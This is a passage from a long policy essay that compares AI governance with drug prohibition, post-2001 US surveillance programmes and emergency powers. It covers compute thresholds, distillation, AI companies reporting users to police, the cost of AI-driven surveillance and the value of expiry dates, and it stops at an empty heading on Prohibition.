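The opioid crisis began with too little control. Purdue marketed OxyContin aggressively from 1996, with a label that falsely described it as less open to abuse than other opioids. Overdose deaths from prescription painkillers nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Governments then tightened prescribing without providing much more treatment for pain or addiction, as *Shifting drug markets in North America* describes, and many people who were already dependent turned to illegal suppliers. Stricter rules in 1996 would have prevented some of those people from becoming dependent, but by 2010 anyone restricting pills had to deal with existing demand.

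In February 2021, an Oregon ballot measure, Measure 110, replaced criminal penalties for possessing a small amount of any drug with a $100 fine, which people could cancel by calling a health hotline. Few people called, and money for treatment arrived slowly. Overdose deaths rose steeply, and residents complained about drug use in the streets. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, starting September 1.

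Fentanyl reached the West Coast at about the same time as the new law, so researchers have struggled to separate the two:

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer (2023) | Compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states | 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent |
| Joshi and colleagues (2023) | A similar comparison, over the first year | No clear effect |
| Zoorob and colleagues (2024) | Also allowed for the date when fentanyl spread through each state's drug supply | No effect |

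The third approach is the most convincing, because fentanyl had raised deaths in eastern states that changed no laws. It would miss some of the harm if decriminalisation had sped up fentanyl's arrival, but there is little sign of that. Deaths in Oregon fell after the reversal, as they did in most of the country. The experiment is also a weak test of the iron law, because making and selling drugs remained crimes throughout, so dealers had the same reasons as before to prefer compact products.

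### More capability from fewer chips

An AI developer who cannot get enough chips can try to get more out of each one. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China to satisfy the American export limits of 2022. It is a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers explained in 2025 that they had avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips because the slower links made it inefficient, so at least that part of the design was a response to the controls.

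It is harder to say whether the controls made the model cheaper overall. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers that the model uses at each step) and each token, or fragment of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 12 times as many, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. That model came out five months earlier and performed no better on most tests. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.5 in five months.

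But Llama is a poor baseline, because Meta chose a plain design to keep training stable. DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", in which only a fraction of the model works on each token. Google researchers, who had no shortage of chips, had developed this technique for language models by 2017. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that costs were falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly on that trend. He supports chip controls and had a motive to play down the surprise, but he compared V3 with more efficient American models. The controls probably shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering and made savings more urgent, but most of the gain would have come anyway. Developers with plenty of chips also want efficiency, because it lets them train a better model on the same hardware.

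Efficiency does not make a model more dangerous to its users in the way that potency makes fentanyl more dangerous than heroin. Any harm would come from rules that use training compute to select models for scrutiny. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law in force since January 2026 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the European figure. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps halving every eight months, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

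No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run small to escape such a threshold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but the apparent reason was commercial. OpenAI had found that extra training on reasoning problems gave a better return than a larger initial run.

### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer avoid some of the work of training. The developer sends a strong model many questions, saves its answers, discards the bad ones and trains a weaker model to imitate the rest. DeepSeek tested this method when it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It trained one copy of an open model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error on reasoning problems, and another copy on R1's answers. The distilled copy solved 73 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics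 exam, compared with 47 percent for the other copy.

The final step of distillation can take very little computation. Also in January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1, a reasoning model they had made by training another open 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, too little for any monitor of data centres to notice. But training the starting model had already taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as for DeepSeek-V3, so distillation still depended on an earlier large training run.

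Distillation is also normal where chips are unrestricted. Google and Meta use their largest models to train smaller ones that cost less to run. The practice becomes less visible when a developer copies a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies could not have opened ordinary accounts there. The accusation relies on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it named. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that its training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models but that it had not copied them deliberately.

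Chip controls may strengthen the incentive to copy, because imitating good answers takes less compute than discovering them by trial and error. But a company with unlimited chips might still copy to save time, and nobody has measured how much the controls increase copying.

Since 2024, OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its reasoning models' working, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This makes the models harder to copy through distillation, but it also gives independent safety researchers less to examine.

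### Models that are harder to watch

UNODC observed that cocaine is easier to control than amphetamines, because coca grows far from where cocaine is used, while people can make amphetamines in a kitchen. AI systems also vary in how easy they are to control. A company that runs a large model in its own data centre can watch for misuse and close accounts. A 32-billion-parameter open-weights model, once compressed, fits on a single good graphics card, and nobody else sees what the user asks it. If rules made large models hard to get, some users would switch to small ones, including some of the people the rules were meant to stop.

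Training could also disperse. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents and connected by the ordinary internet. The company had no limit to evade and did this to show that the method worked. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total, so the method is still far from being able to hide the training of a leading model.

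Drug substitution did the most harm when demand persisted and a close substitute was cheap and less controlled. Small and distilled AI models meet those conditions for abilities that leading models had a year or two ago, but not for the newest abilities, because a developer with better methods and more chips can still build something stronger. A limit on very large training runs could therefore delay the most capable models while doing little about older abilities that have become cheap to build.

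A strict cap on the size of training runs might also turn more research towards efficiency. Each improvement would reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and a developer who broke the cap could make a sudden jump in capability with existing chips. However, the cap might slow efficiency research. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past gain in efficiency appears only when models are large, so researchers confined to small runs could miss such gains.

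Legislators can reduce substitution by defining the controlled product more broadly. In 2019, China banned all drugs of the fentanyl class so that chemists could not evade the ban by altering a molecule. Seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. But the trade then moved to Mexico, where gangs made fentanyl from Chinese chemicals. The AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 likewise covered models distilled from a very large one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would cover a serious commercial copy but not s1, which cost far less to make.

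Lowering the threshold far enough to cover s1 would also cover thousands of students and small companies. A regulator could instead test models of any size for dangerous abilities, starting with those that many people download. This would miss models that their owners keep private. Testing after release would also be too late to recall a model with open weights, so the developer would have to run the tests before releasing it.

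## Surveillance after the September 11 attacks and the monitoring of AI use

When a government cannot restrict access to something dangerous, it can monitor the people who might misuse it. The United States did this after September 11, 2001, when 19 hijackers carrying little more than knives and airline tickets killed almost 3,000 people. Over the next decade, its agencies gained wide powers to collect communications and records. They interpreted some of these powers in secret and used others mostly for purposes unrelated to terrorism. AI companies now scan their users' conversations for signs of danger, and after several killings, politicians have pressed them to report more people to the police.

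### From an emergency order to a national database

President Bush responded to the attacks with a classified order that let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect communications and phone records without going to a court. He renewed it every 30 to 45 days. In October 2001 Congress also passed the USA PATRIOT Act, whose Section 215 let the FBI obtain a court order for business records relevant to an investigation. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the government to collect the phone records under Section 215 instead of the president's order. The court meets in secret and at that time heard only from government lawyers.

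The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, later investigated the programme. Its chairman described the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Certain phone companies had to hand over nearly all their call records every day. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not what was said, and the NSA kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to determine that there was reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then look up everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with that second group.

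If each phone number has n contacts and no contacts overlap, a search three steps out from a suspect's number reaches n + n² + n³ others. With 100 contacts each, that is 1,010,100 numbers, compared with 10,100 after two steps. Real contacts overlap, so the true figure would be smaller. From late 2012 the database ran these searches automatically for every approved number and stored the results, which analysts could search without a new finding of suspicion.

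The legal basis was weak. The government treated every phone record in the country as "relevant" because a few of them might turn out to be. The board replied that this reading left the word with no limit, and that Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain records but did not authorise the NSA to collect anything. The surveillance court first explained its reasoning in an opinion in August 2013, seven years after approving the programme and almost three months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed it to the press. Between the approval and the leak, Congress extended Section 215 twice, while the public could not know what the law was allowing.

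### What the phone records achieved

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. Otherwise, Medine said, it mostly duplicated what the FBI learned by other means.

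Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the programme. Brand argued that it was worth keeping even if it had not yet stopped a plot, because it might prove useful in a future emergency. But the government could already get suspects' phone records with ordinary court orders, so the programme added little protection even in an emergency.

The board saw no sign that anyone had deliberately abused the records, and it attributed the NSA's rule violations to the programme's size and complexity. It described the harm as a loss of privacy for nearly everyone with a phone, and the risk that a later government would use the records to intimidate people.

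Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, from which the NSA could request a suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. The smaller programme did little better. According to the board's later review, it cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI new information twice, which led to one investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

### Section 702 and the searches for Americans

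Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, has produced much more. It lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The court approves the rules once a year and does not review each target, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American emails one of these targets, the email is collected too, and officials can then search the collected communications for that American's messages without a warrant.

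When the privacy board reviewed Section 702 in 2023, none of its members wanted Congress to let it lapse, according to a statement by two of them in CyberScoop. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, credits the program with helping to capture terrorists and defend against cyberattacks. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information from Section 702 surveillance. That figure indicates how much the agencies use the material, but not how much they could have learned in other ways.

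The searches for Americans are harder to defend. The FBI made close to 5 million of them from 2019 to 2022, according to extracts from the 2023 report that the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, has published. The extracts also say that the government could not identify any criminal prosecution that resulted from one. Foreign intelligence often has aims other than prosecution, and the 2026 staff report says that such searches have helped to avert threats to life. Three of the five members nevertheless wanted the searches to require court approval.

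In an April 2022 opinion, the FISA Court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up participants in the George Floyd protests of 2020, people with alleged ties to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Broukhim and Jovanovic (2023) note in *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* that in some cases analysts did not know precisely what they were looking for. The number of searches fell by roughly half after a simple software change required agents to choose to include Section 702 data in a search.

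The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Some of this fall may not be real, because Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents find Americans' messages through uncounted and unchecked searches. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says the true total for 2024 is probably unknowable and the 2025 totals are also incomplete, because a secret court opinion of March 2026 reportedly found similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. The opinion requires the agencies to re-engineer the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026).

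According to the staff report, the FBI's earlier tool posed minimal privacy risk because it mostly narrowed down results that agents had already retrieved. Outsiders cannot check this while the court's opinion stays secret. The board is also a weaker check than it was. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving Beth Williams, who had dissented from the 2023 report, as its only member.

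Tighter rules may also have drawbacks. Government officials told the board's staff that some agents now avoid searches because of the paperwork or because a mistake could damage their careers. Some of the searches they skip might have been useful.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Its supporters want to revive it through the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), while opponents want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. In a ruling made public in January 2025, federal judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that one such search had violated the Constitution, but she did not exclude the evidence. A warrant requirement for these searches would not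 protect the foreigners whom the programme targets.

### A terrorism power in drug cases

Secondary use is the use of a power or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. It is easiest to measure in delayed-notice warrants, which let police search a home and tell the owner weeks later. Some courts had allowed such searches before 2001, and Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act wrote them into federal law. Courts issued 47 of these warrants under the new section before April 2003. VICE News reported that requests grew from 3,970 in fiscal 2010 to 11,129 in 2013, with fewer than 1 percent for terrorism.

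By fiscal 2020, courts were issuing close to 20,000 delayed-notice search warrants a year. More than 70 percent were for drug cases, and authorities used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*. U.S. Courts figures for 2018 put the drug share at 72 percent.

These searches were legal because Section 213 never limited the warrants to terrorism. A judge also had to find probable cause each time, so the searches were much better controlled than the phone-records database. But the Justice Department had defended the power as a way to stop terrorists before they struck, whereas police use it mainly against drug dealers.

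Section 702 has broadened too. It grew out of Bush's emergency order against terrorism, and its uses now include intelligence on foreign governments and weapons proliferation. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking and told the agencies to allow the data to be used to vet foreign travellers. Lawmakers at least voted on those additions in public. Once an agency holds a large collection of data, using it for something new takes little extra effort, so someone will usually want to.

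### Did people stop looking things up?

People may also give up lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they think someone is watching, which is known as a chilling effect. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing people's behavior before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs from January 2012 to August 2014. The method fits a trend line that can jump and change slope at a chosen date:

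views = a + bt + cP + dPs

Here t counts the months from the start, P is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and s counts the months since the disclosures. The number c measures a sudden change in views, and d measures a change in the trend. Penney found that both were negative. Views dropped by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

Part of that drop probably had other causes. Terrorists bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, which would have raised interest in these articles just before the disclosures and made the later fall look steeper. The data also left out views on mobile phones while readers were switching to them. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop, which makes the switch to phones a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out the effect of the bombing.

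In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People rated each term by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for the riskiest terms fell by a few percent relative to the others. Comparing risky and harmless terms over the same weeks is better than tracking risky terms alone. But a news story can still change interest in one subject, and someone who switched to a more private search engine would look the same in the data as someone who stopped searching.

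Both studies measure what happened when people learned about surveillance that had been going on for years. While it was secret, it could frighten only those who suspected it. The studies are evidence of a real but fairly small effect, and they do not show whether anyone gave up reading or searches that mattered to them.

### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, American phone companies have had to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In the autumn of 2024, news reports and then US officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest companies. The hackers stole large numbers of call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics. They also copied information about American authorities' court-ordered requests. Chinese intelligence could use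 a list of tapped numbers to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

The wiretap law caused only part of the loss. The hackers seem to have entered mainly through poorly maintained network equipment, and phone companies keep call records for billing whether or not the police want them. But the theft of information on wiretaps was a harm of control, since that information would not have existed without the surveillance system. A clearer case occurred in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone's network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

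In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. The FBI had complained about such messaging for years because the police cannot read it.

### AI companies and the police

AI companies have good reasons to watch for misuse. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had stopped a criminal who was using its Claude models to extort at least 17 organisations. In November it said it had disrupted a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign against about 30 targets. Without monitoring, it might have learned of these operations much later or never.

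In August 2025, OpenAI described what it does when software detects that a user may be planning to harm others. Trained staff read the conversation. They can close the account, and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said at the time that it did not report people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

A case in Canada put OpenAI under pressure to lower that threshold. In June 2025 the company's systems flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company saw no credible and imminent threat and only closed the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, and it agreed to report more cases. Two months later Florida's attorney general began investigating the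 company over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

A report from OpenAI to the police might have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge, but it is hard to be sure because the police already knew the killer. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns.

A lower threshold would also affect many innocent people, because killers are so rare. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence, and its software flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 planners and about a million others, and human reviewers will read their private conversations. If the reviewers clear 99 percent of the innocent users and miss none of the planners, they will still report about 10,000 innocent people, or about 11 for every planner.

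When companies scan for child abuse images, a false alarm can harm an innocent person. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his small son's infection to show a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google would not restore his account. American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, but not to search for them. If it did require searches, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and throw out evidence they had found without a warrant. A law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation could run into the same problem.

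People outside AI companies have already found uses for the conversations those companies store. In May 2025 a judge hearing a copyright suit by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, and the order remained in force until September. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, although the users had no part in the dispute. A company's file of flagged conversations would also attract hackers like Salt Typhoon, because the company would already have picked out the ones that could ruin or incriminate someone.

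Laws could require companies to report credible threats to life without recreating these problems. They could bar the police from using the reports to pursue lesser offences, let companies keep flagged chats only for a short time, and make them publish how many people they report. Police forces would have to publish how many of those reports proved useful, since the phone-records programme ran for more than a decade before an outside body examined its usefulness and published the findings.

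A chilling effect may matter more for chatbots than for Wikipedia. People ask chatbots about illness, abuse, debts and thoughts they would not admit to a friend. A person with violent fantasies who fears a visit from the police might stop talking to a chatbot that could have urged them to get help. It is still uncertain whether many users hold back in this way.

### Identity checks for buyers of compute

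Checking who rents large amounts of computing power would affect far fewer people than monitoring AI use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a similar scheme in 2023, based on the rules that make banks identify their customers. Their scheme would cover only the customers who use the most compute.

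A high threshold would exempt almost everyone from monitoring, because very few customers rent enough chips to reach it. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months.

Banking shows what can happen when such rules apply to everyone. The PATRIOT Act strengthened banks' duty to identify customers, and American financial institutions now file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, most of which probably lead to no further action. Some banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that work in poor or war-torn countries, because checking these customers costs more than their accounts earn. If the compute threshold for customer checks were low, a cloud company might turn away a university in Pakistan for the same reason.

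### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Some philosophers have asked whether a technology could be so dangerous that only mass surveillance would make it safe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

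Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and cities could not survive. Preventing this would require the ability to stop almost anyone, anywhere, from taking a forbidden step. In an extreme version of such a system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers if it detects suspicious activity. Bostrom put the cost at less than 1 percent of the world's output. He does not recommend building the system now, and he warns that it could help a tyrant.

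The argument is valid if such a technology exists and nothing less would contain it. But the surveillance would have to be almost perfect. If one person in 100 million would use the weapon, there are about 80 such people in a world of 8 billion. A system with a 99 percent chance of stopping each of them has only a 45 percent chance (0.99⁸⁰) of stopping them all. If the chance of stopping each one is 99.9 percent, the chance of stopping them all is 92 percent. Whoever ran the system could also watch every journalist, judge and opposition politician. The FBI searched for campaign donors even though a court supervised it and it had far less data.

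### How long data centres remain a substitute

Governing AI does not yet require mass surveillance, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre. A government can count the chips in a few dozen such places and check the largest training runs without learning what any citizen reads or says. This is far less intrusive than watching people, which is a good reason to prefer controls on large-scale compute as long as they work.

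They will work less well as training gets cheaper. A server with eight H100 chips performs about 10²³ operations in a year, a thousandth of 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall a thousandfold in under seven years. Thousands of universities and companies could then train a model that today needs one of the largest training runs. Faster chips would bring that date forward, while the smaller efficiency gains available to small training runs could delay it.

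Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so monitoring large data centres does little about a dangerous model once its weights are public. To prevent misuse, a government would then have to monitor small computers and their owners, or ask every hardware seller to do it.

Before that point, governments can strengthen defences that do not depend on knowing who the attacker is, by checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and repairing weaknesses in common software. If those defences are good enough, the publication of a dangerous model is a weaker reason to monitor everyone. Delaying the release of weights can allow time for this work, but achieves little if nobody does it.

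### Cheap watching

AI also makes surveillance much cheaper because it reduces the number of people needed. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used roughly 180,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. Even with computers, the NSA had to limit what its analysts read, because people read slowly.

Language models remove most of that limit. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price already available for small models in 2025, reading a year of one person's speech would cost less than a dollar. Doing this for all Americans would cost about $260 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the United States spends on intelligence. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but many of the conversations that matter are already text on a company's servers.

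The same technology can make monitoring less intrusive. Software could read a conversation, report only whether it contains a serious threat and delete everything else, so that no employee sees an innocent user's chat. But the operator could switch the search from bomb plots to strike organisers by rewriting one instruction, without new cameras, staff or budget requests that outsiders might notice. Outside auditors would therefore need a record of every instruction the system receives, from every tool that can reach the data. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans omitted searches made with the filtering tool, and Congress relied on that count when debating whether to require warrants.

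## Why emergency controls outlast their purpose

Many emergency powers, including some the United States adopted after September 11, have lasted far longer than the emergency. Yet Prohibition, which should have been among the hardest controls to remove because it was in the Constitution, ended after less than fourteen years. An AI limit adopted hastily after an accident could remain long after researchers had solved the problem that prompted it, or it could be lifted before they solved it.

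### Why stopping is harder than starting

Governments usually start a control when a danger is vivid and few politicians want to oppose action. Ending one is harder, even when it costs more than it saves. Suppose a control costs the public $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $200 million of damage a year on average, so the public would be $800 million a year better off without it. But in a country of 340 million people, ending it saves each person about $3 a year, which is too little to notice. The official who ends it gets no thanks and runs a small risk of being blamed for the disaster.

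Experience rarely settles whether to keep an emergency control, because few laws define what would count as success. Supporters credit the control when no disaster happens and ask for a stronger one after a disaster. Over time, an agency's staff and budget come to depend on the control, and companies may be selling the equipment it requires.

American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes in 2006, more than four years after a man failed to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. They stopped in July 2025. Millions of people noticed the nuisance, but each lost only a minute or two and had little reason to organise against it.

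### The ratchet and its critics

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of why emergency controls outlast their purpose. He argued that government grows in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. For example, if federal spending rises from 10 percent of the economy to 40 percent in a war and then falls to 15, the lasting increase is five percentage points. Higgs thought that crises also change what people expect of government, which makes the next expansion easier. The book's publisher, the Independent Institute, says that by conventional measures the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900.

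The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2014), that most of this growth would probably have happened without wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) applies the thesis to more recent crises and discusses supporting evidence, though it appeared in a journal that Higgs edited for many years.

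Cowen's objection is strong against the ratchet as an explanation of big government, but weaker against the narrower claim that emergency powers remain available for new uses. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with Germany. But emergency controls do not always last. The United States dropped most of its price controls and rationing within about two years of the end of the Second World War.

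### Sixty words from September 2001

Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised the president to use force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harboured such people. The central sentence is 60 words long and sets no expiry date. *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026) notes that many members of Congress believed they were approving force only against people with a real connection to the attacks.

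Government lawyers extended the authorisation in small steps. They first read it to cover "associated forces" that had joined al-Qaeda's fight. In 2014 they applied it to the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, although al-Qaeda had disowned the group that February. By 2021, presidents had cited the authorisation for operations in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University count reported in Bomboy's *Looking Back* (2026). On December 25, 2025, American forces struck Islamic State sites in Nigeria under it, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

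The authorisation also remains the legal basis for detention at Guantanamo Bay. The United States has held about 780 men there since 2002, most of them without charge, and 15 remained in early 2025. A bill to repeal the authorisation has made no progress in the House since Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that successive administrations have stretched the authorisation beyond any reasonable reading.

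Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who served in the Bush administration, thinks the 2001 authorisation no longer matters very much, because presidents now rely more on their own constitutional powers and Congress has approved the campaign against terrorists in other ways. The White House report supports his view. It cites only the president's constitutional powers for the 2025 attacks on Iran, the Houthis in Yemen and suspected drug boats. It lists the Nigerian strike under those powers on its first page and under the 2001 authorisation on its second. Repealing the authorisation would therefore end much less than supporters of repeal hope.

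A president who wants more legal support for an action can still use an old authorisation. In 2002 Congress passed a law authorising the Iraq war, and it did not repeal the law until December 2025, more than 22 years after Saddam Hussein fell. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited the law to help justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

### When expiry dates work

Congress set an expiry date for 16 of the surveillance provisions in the PATRIOT Act of 2001, including Section 215, which the government later used to collect phone records in bulk. It set no expiry date for Section 213, which allows delayed-notice searches, so Congress never had to vote on that power again, even after the police were using it mainly in drug cases.

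The expiry dates did little at first. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, and it kept extending Section 215 while the public did not know about the bulk collection. The next deadline after Edward Snowden's leak was June 1, 2015. By then an oversight board had found that the bulk collection had hardly any benefit, and a federal appeals court had ruled that Section 215 did not permit it. Because the law was about to expire, Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, needed votes to keep it, and he could not find enough to extend it unchanged.

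An expiry date also achieves little if renewal is a formality. A national emergency in the United States lapses unless the president renews it each year, but the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. The law behind American export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place for 17 years. Its 2018 replacement, which is the legal basis for today's limits on AI chips, has no expiry date.

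### Sanctions on Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept its sanctions on Iraq to make the country disarm, but set no expiry date. Ending them required a new decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto, so they would stay as long as the United States wanted them, even if Iraq satisfied France, Russia and China. The Council lifted most of them in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam Hussein.

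Income per person in Iraq fell from about $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). Campaigners claimed that sanctions had killed half a million children. In a 1996 television interview, Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, did not dispute the number and said "we think the price is worth it", an answer she later regretted.

The number was wrong. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace how it arose and fell apart:

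| Survey | Who did the interviews | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, 1995 | Iraqi government staff, for a UN agency | 33 before sanctions, about 245 after |
| Central and southern Iraq, 1999 | Iraqi government staff, with Unicef | 56 in 1984–89, 131 in 1994–99 |
| All Iraq, 2004, 2006 and 2011 | Survey teams working after Saddam's fall | About 40 in 1995–2000, with no large rise after 1990 |

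The 1995 survey led to an estimate of 567,000 deaths. When researchers returned with foreign supervisors, many mothers did not confirm the deaths the survey had recorded. Few people noticed the correction. The 1999 survey was larger and seemed more reliable, and an independent panel found no fault with it. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when staff entered the data.

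Later surveys could also be wrong, because women may forget or leave out deaths from long ago. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and had every household interviewed again, but the rates stayed low. Three surveys agree, which is strong evidence against a doubling of the child death rate. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a rebuttal from a campaign group, says that Iraqis held funerals for children almost daily, but a country of that size would have done so whether or not the rate had doubled.

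Even after the correction, sanctions may have killed children, because child mortality might have fallen without them, as it did in neighbouring countries. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen. As a hypothetical example, if sanctions kept the rate at 40 deaths per 1,000 births when it would otherwise have been 35, then with roughly 690,000 births a year they killed about 3,500 children a year, or some 44,000 in all. Dyson and Cetorelli think sanctions were a very small part of the harm that Iraqis suffered under Saddam. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a study of many countries, finds that sanctions cause deaths on a scale similar to armed conflict. But it finds the strongest effects for unilateral and American sanctions, and those on Iraq came from the UN.

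Opponents of sanctions cited the false figure against the United States and Britain. Tony Blair also used it in 2010 to defend the invasion, telling the Chilcot inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 since Saddam's removal. Anyone who wants a control lifted has a reason to exaggerate its harm, and a government that restricts access to the victims can exaggerate it convincingly.

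### How Prohibition ended

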